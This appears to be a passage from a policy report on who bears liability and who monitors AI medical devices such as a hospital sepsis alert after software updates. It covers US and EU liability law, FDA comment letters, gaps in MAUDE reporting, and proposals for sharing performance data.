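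Under two Supreme Court decisions, patients' ability to bring state-law claims over a device's design depends largely on its FDA review route. They seldom can if the device went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008), but they generally can if it came through the 510(k) route (*Medtronic v. Lohr*, 1996). More than 96% of AI devices use the 510(k) route, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), so most of their makers are not protected from such claims.

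A device maker can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. It is less clear whether a vendor has met that duty if it emails the IT department about version 2 and the message never reaches the surgical wards. The vendor would argue that it had warned its customer, and the patient would argue that telling IT staff does not count as warning the people treating her.

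The patient would also have to prove that the change caused the harm, normally on the standard of "more likely than not". The invented figures for version 2 show how hard this could be:

| | Septic patients version 2 misses | Of these, flagged by version 1 | Chance that version 1 would have flagged such a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an operation | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| All others | 40 | 12 | 30% |

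A surgical patient could therefore say that the update was probably why he got no alert, while a patient on another ward could not. But a court might not accept such percentages as proof about one person. If the hospital has stored the inputs, it can run version 1 on that patient's data to find out whether that version would have produced an alert. The patient would still have to show that an alert would have led to earlier treatment, and that earlier treatment would have helped.

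The rule is clearer for European manufacturers under the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability on the grounds that a defect arose after the sale if an update under its control caused the defect. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. This helps the patient if version 2 is defective, but it probably does not settle who is liable when a hospital's own laboratory code is at fault.

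Some doctors worry that they will be blamed because they are the people patients meet. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, complained in 2024 about a new federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Law360 reported him as saying that if an algorithm led to discrimination, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now". That overstates the rule, which also applies to hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding. But doctors do usually know less about the algorithm than either the hospital or the vendor.

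### Hospitals and developers before the FDA

In October 2026, provider groups lobbied the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). They were responding to the FDA's discussion paper on these devices, which drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*). The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on the closing date, 19 October (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

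The association had given its reasons in its December 2025 letter, a response to an earlier FDA request for comments on how AI devices perform in real use. It argued that vendors must be responsible for the "ongoing integrity of the tools they sell", because hospitals can hardly find flaws in a model whose workings they cannot see. Rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to monitor AI tools, and many have not adopted them for this reason. The association wanted vendor standards that included performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. The American College of Surgeons took a similar position, according to MedTech Dive.

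These are good reasons to hold vendors responsible for a bad version. They are weaker for faults that arise inside one hospital, such as those caused by a new laboratory code. The vendor's pooled results can hide these faults.

The American Hospital Association also asked the FDA to exempt decision-support and administrative tools from monitoring standards, arguing that hospitals often build decision-support tools for a particular problem and a limited time, such as six months. Many tools stay in use longer. The Mayo Clinic's palliative care model, for example, had been running for about five years when its team described the monitoring. If a sepsis tool qualified as decision support that the law does not treat as a device, the FDA would not require its vendor to monitor it, and monitoring would be left to the hospital.

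In response to the 2025 request, device companies said existing rules were mostly enough. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, their largest US trade group, considered the FDA's quality-management rules "robust" and warned that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models may carry lower risk and may not need monitoring after release.

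A locked model is easier to test than one that changes by itself, but it can still drift, as the model for nausea after surgery seems to have done during the pandemic.

In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported rating a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. But the Chamber, whose members include health systems, device makers and suppliers of foundation models, does not want the rating to become a new classification system in practice. It fears that companies would design products to stay just below a boundary instead of making them safer.

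The Chamber also wants the rating to account for any qualified person who reviews the output before it affects care. This is reasonable if the reviewer catches most errors, but experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers often do not. If a device gets a lower rating because a doctor reviews its output, and she then misses the errors, she has taken on part of the responsibility and the patient is no safer. Before lowering a rating because of human review, the FDA could ask for evidence that reviewers notice the device's typical errors.

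The FDA has not decided between these positions. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Rick Abramson, director of the agency's digital health centre, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance". Even if the FDA introduced the confidential file for foundation models, device makers would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Arnold & Porter add that monitoring may also have to include the underlying model. The FDA therefore seems to place responsibility on the device maker before the model's supplier, but this does not settle how much hospitals must do.

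In comments on the 2025 request, Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed. These burdens rarely appear in the usual measures. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist who has a chronic illness, wanted openness about when models are updated. Hospitals and developers were mostly arguing about who should do the monitoring, but giving the job to either would not ensure that patients are told when a program used in their care changes.

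A workable division of responsibility might follow what each party can control. The vendor would answer for how a version performs across its customers and for warning them about its weaknesses. The hospital would answer for its data feeds, settings and staff, and the clinician for her response to the patient. The contract would also have to cover shared failures, such as when a hospital starts using a new code without announcing it and the program accepts the unknown code but does not flag it.

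### Why failures go unreported

Other hospitals can learn from a failure only if someone reports it. Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026) that failures often go unreported. He thinks a report to the FDA is most likely when a specific patient has been injured and the link to the AI is obvious, though even then it is not certain.

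Many of the failures described earlier do not fit that pattern. With the University of Pennsylvania's end-of-life prompts, the Epic Sepsis Model and the algorithm based on past spending, nobody could easily identify one injured patient and trace the harm to the program.

Price adds that there is no regular route for reporting problems with workflow or with performance in particular groups. Such problems can be more dangerous than technical faults. He cites a study of reports to the FDA about machine-learning devices, where most reports concerned technical faults, but problems with how people used the device were four times as likely to harm patients.

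Poor performance in one group is also hard to recognise without a baseline. Of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, results were reported by sex for fewer than a third and by age for fewer than a quarter. If the sepsis alert did badly in women over 80, a hospital might not be able to tell whether an update had caused the problem or it had been there from the start.

### What the reporting routes miss

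The main US route is MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events involving medical devices. Other routes cover some of its gaps.

| Route | Who reports what | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE | Manufacturers: deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals: deaths and serious injuries | Software that is not a device, and gradual decline |
| US patient safety organisations | Hospitals report events voluntarily and in confidence | Anything a hospital chooses not to send |
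| EU device law | Manufacturers: serious incidents, and significant increases in lesser ones | Problems that hospitals never pass on |
| Article 26 of the AI Act, when it applies | Hospitals: risks and serious incidents | Systems that are not high-risk, probably including many drafting tools |
| The vendor's complaint line | Anyone at the hospital | Other customers may never hear of it |

EU device law requires manufacturers to report significant increases in less serious incidents. This requirement comes closest to what monitoring needs because it applies to the rate of incidents rather than to a single injury. But a manufacturer can calculate that rate only if hospitals report incidents that did little harm.

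In the United States, neither clinicians nor patients are personally required by law to report to MAUDE. Manufacturers, reporting on their own devices, submit almost 97% of all reports, while voluntary reporters submit 0.7%.

Price also cites a study by Babic and colleagues of every report about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Five devices accounted for 98% of the reports. Those five probably did not have nearly all the faults, so a lack of reports about a device is poor evidence that it works. Most reports described the problem only as a "malfunction", and many fields were empty. The American Hospital Association wants the form to include the stability of the algorithm and any shift between the training data and the patients. A field for the software version would be just as useful, since it could show that reports began after an update.

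Reports can also arrive too late to help. Almost a third of MAUDE reports on all medical devices are late, and most of those are more than six months late. If another hospital had the same laboratory fault, which lowered sensitivity from 80% to 66%, it would miss about 35 more septic patients in six months. More than 40% of recalls of AI devices happen within a year of clearance, so warnings may be most valuable in that first year.

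The eight patients from the start of this section show how little might reach the database. If the alert is a device, the hospital must report the death within ten working days of having information suggesting that the alert may have contributed. It would also have to report any serious injury among the other seven, but it has no duty to report the malfunction itself. If the data analyst had repaired the code on Wednesday and nobody had traced the patients, the hospital would have known of no injury to report.

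### Sharing what hospitals learn

Price wants hospitals and developers to share successes as well as failures. The FDA is considering how to measure AI devices in real use, and he sees this as the moment to build a system that also records where a tool works well. A hospital that already sends data on groups for whom the tool does badly can include those for whom it does well with little extra effort. Successful changes to workflow are harder to standardise, and for these he suggests a shared collection of best practices, like the one the Health AI Partnership is developing.

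The proposal is attractive, but isolated reports of success could mislead. Suppose 50 hospitals use the sepsis alert and each has ten septic patients a year on dialysis. If the alert's sensitivity in this group is 80% everywhere, it will catch all ten patients at about five hospitals by chance. If only those five publish, others may copy a workflow that made no difference. Results from all 50 would cover 500 patients, enough to estimate sensitivity to within 3.5 percentage points. Shared results are therefore useful mainly if every hospital reports, including those with unremarkable results.

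That requires either a mandate or a reward. Price points to Cosmos, a product from Epic, the record-system company that made the sepsis model mentioned earlier. Hospitals that share patient records with Epic can see predictions based on the outcomes of similar patients elsewhere. This suggests that hospitals will share data if they get something in return. But Price objects that one company then gets most of the benefit, and Epic's own algorithms have sometimes performed poorly in new places.

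He argues that treating information about how AI performs as property is "deeply unhelpful". He doubts that compulsory sharing would discourage innovation, since most hospitals improve a tool because they want it to work, and adapting one is relatively cheap. He cites an estimate of $90,000 to validate a kidney model and fit it into local care, compared with more than $215,000 to develop it from scratch.

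This is more convincing for hospitals than for vendors, which could lose sales if every customer saw where their product performs badly. Price would make disclosure a condition of FDA authorisation or of certification for record software. But for certification he cites the rule on source attributes as precedent, and ONC is ending that rule.

Another obstacle is that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring. Price suggests using the FDA's future monitoring systems for both purposes, and having Medicare and Medicaid tie payment for AI to sharing results. Payment should depend on complete reporting, because paying for good results would give hospitals a reason to look less closely. It would also have to favour small hospitals, where monitoring costs more per admission.

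The Paragon Health Institute, a US health-policy think tank, is more cautious. It argues that surveillance shared between the FDA and private organisations will succeed only if those organisations have enough reason to contribute voluntarily, and that high costs could slow the adoption of AI. It would first narrow the surveillance, since not all AI is unpredictable and some unpredictable devices pose little risk. This is a fair objection to monitoring everything equally, but the argument for relying on voluntary reports is less persuasive because they add so little to MAUDE.

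Price considers requiring disclosure of safety problems almost entirely beneficial. A hospital's lawyers might disagree, because a hospital that looks for faults creates evidence that it knew of them. US law reduces this risk by generally keeping a hospital's mandatory device reports out of private lawsuits, but a patient's lawyers can still try to obtain the underlying records. Protecting hospitals that report promptly might increase reporting as much as another mandate would.

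### The FDA's contract with ECRI

In December 2026 the FDA announced a contract with ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation, to monitor AI devices in real use. The programme, which has no results yet, involves 12 months of hospital data, a public tool and tests of devices.

A programme like this could find failures that nobody reports, because it does not depend on someone connecting an injured patient with an algorithm. It will detect harmful updates more reliably if the data show which version each hospital was running. Suppose ten hospitals like the invented one contributed a year of data on the sepsis alert, and for three months all of them used a version with a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80%. The average for the year would be 77.5%, which might not worry anyone. Sorting the same data by version would separate out the 1,250 septic patients from those three months, enough to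 measure that version's sensitivity to within about 2.5 percentage points.
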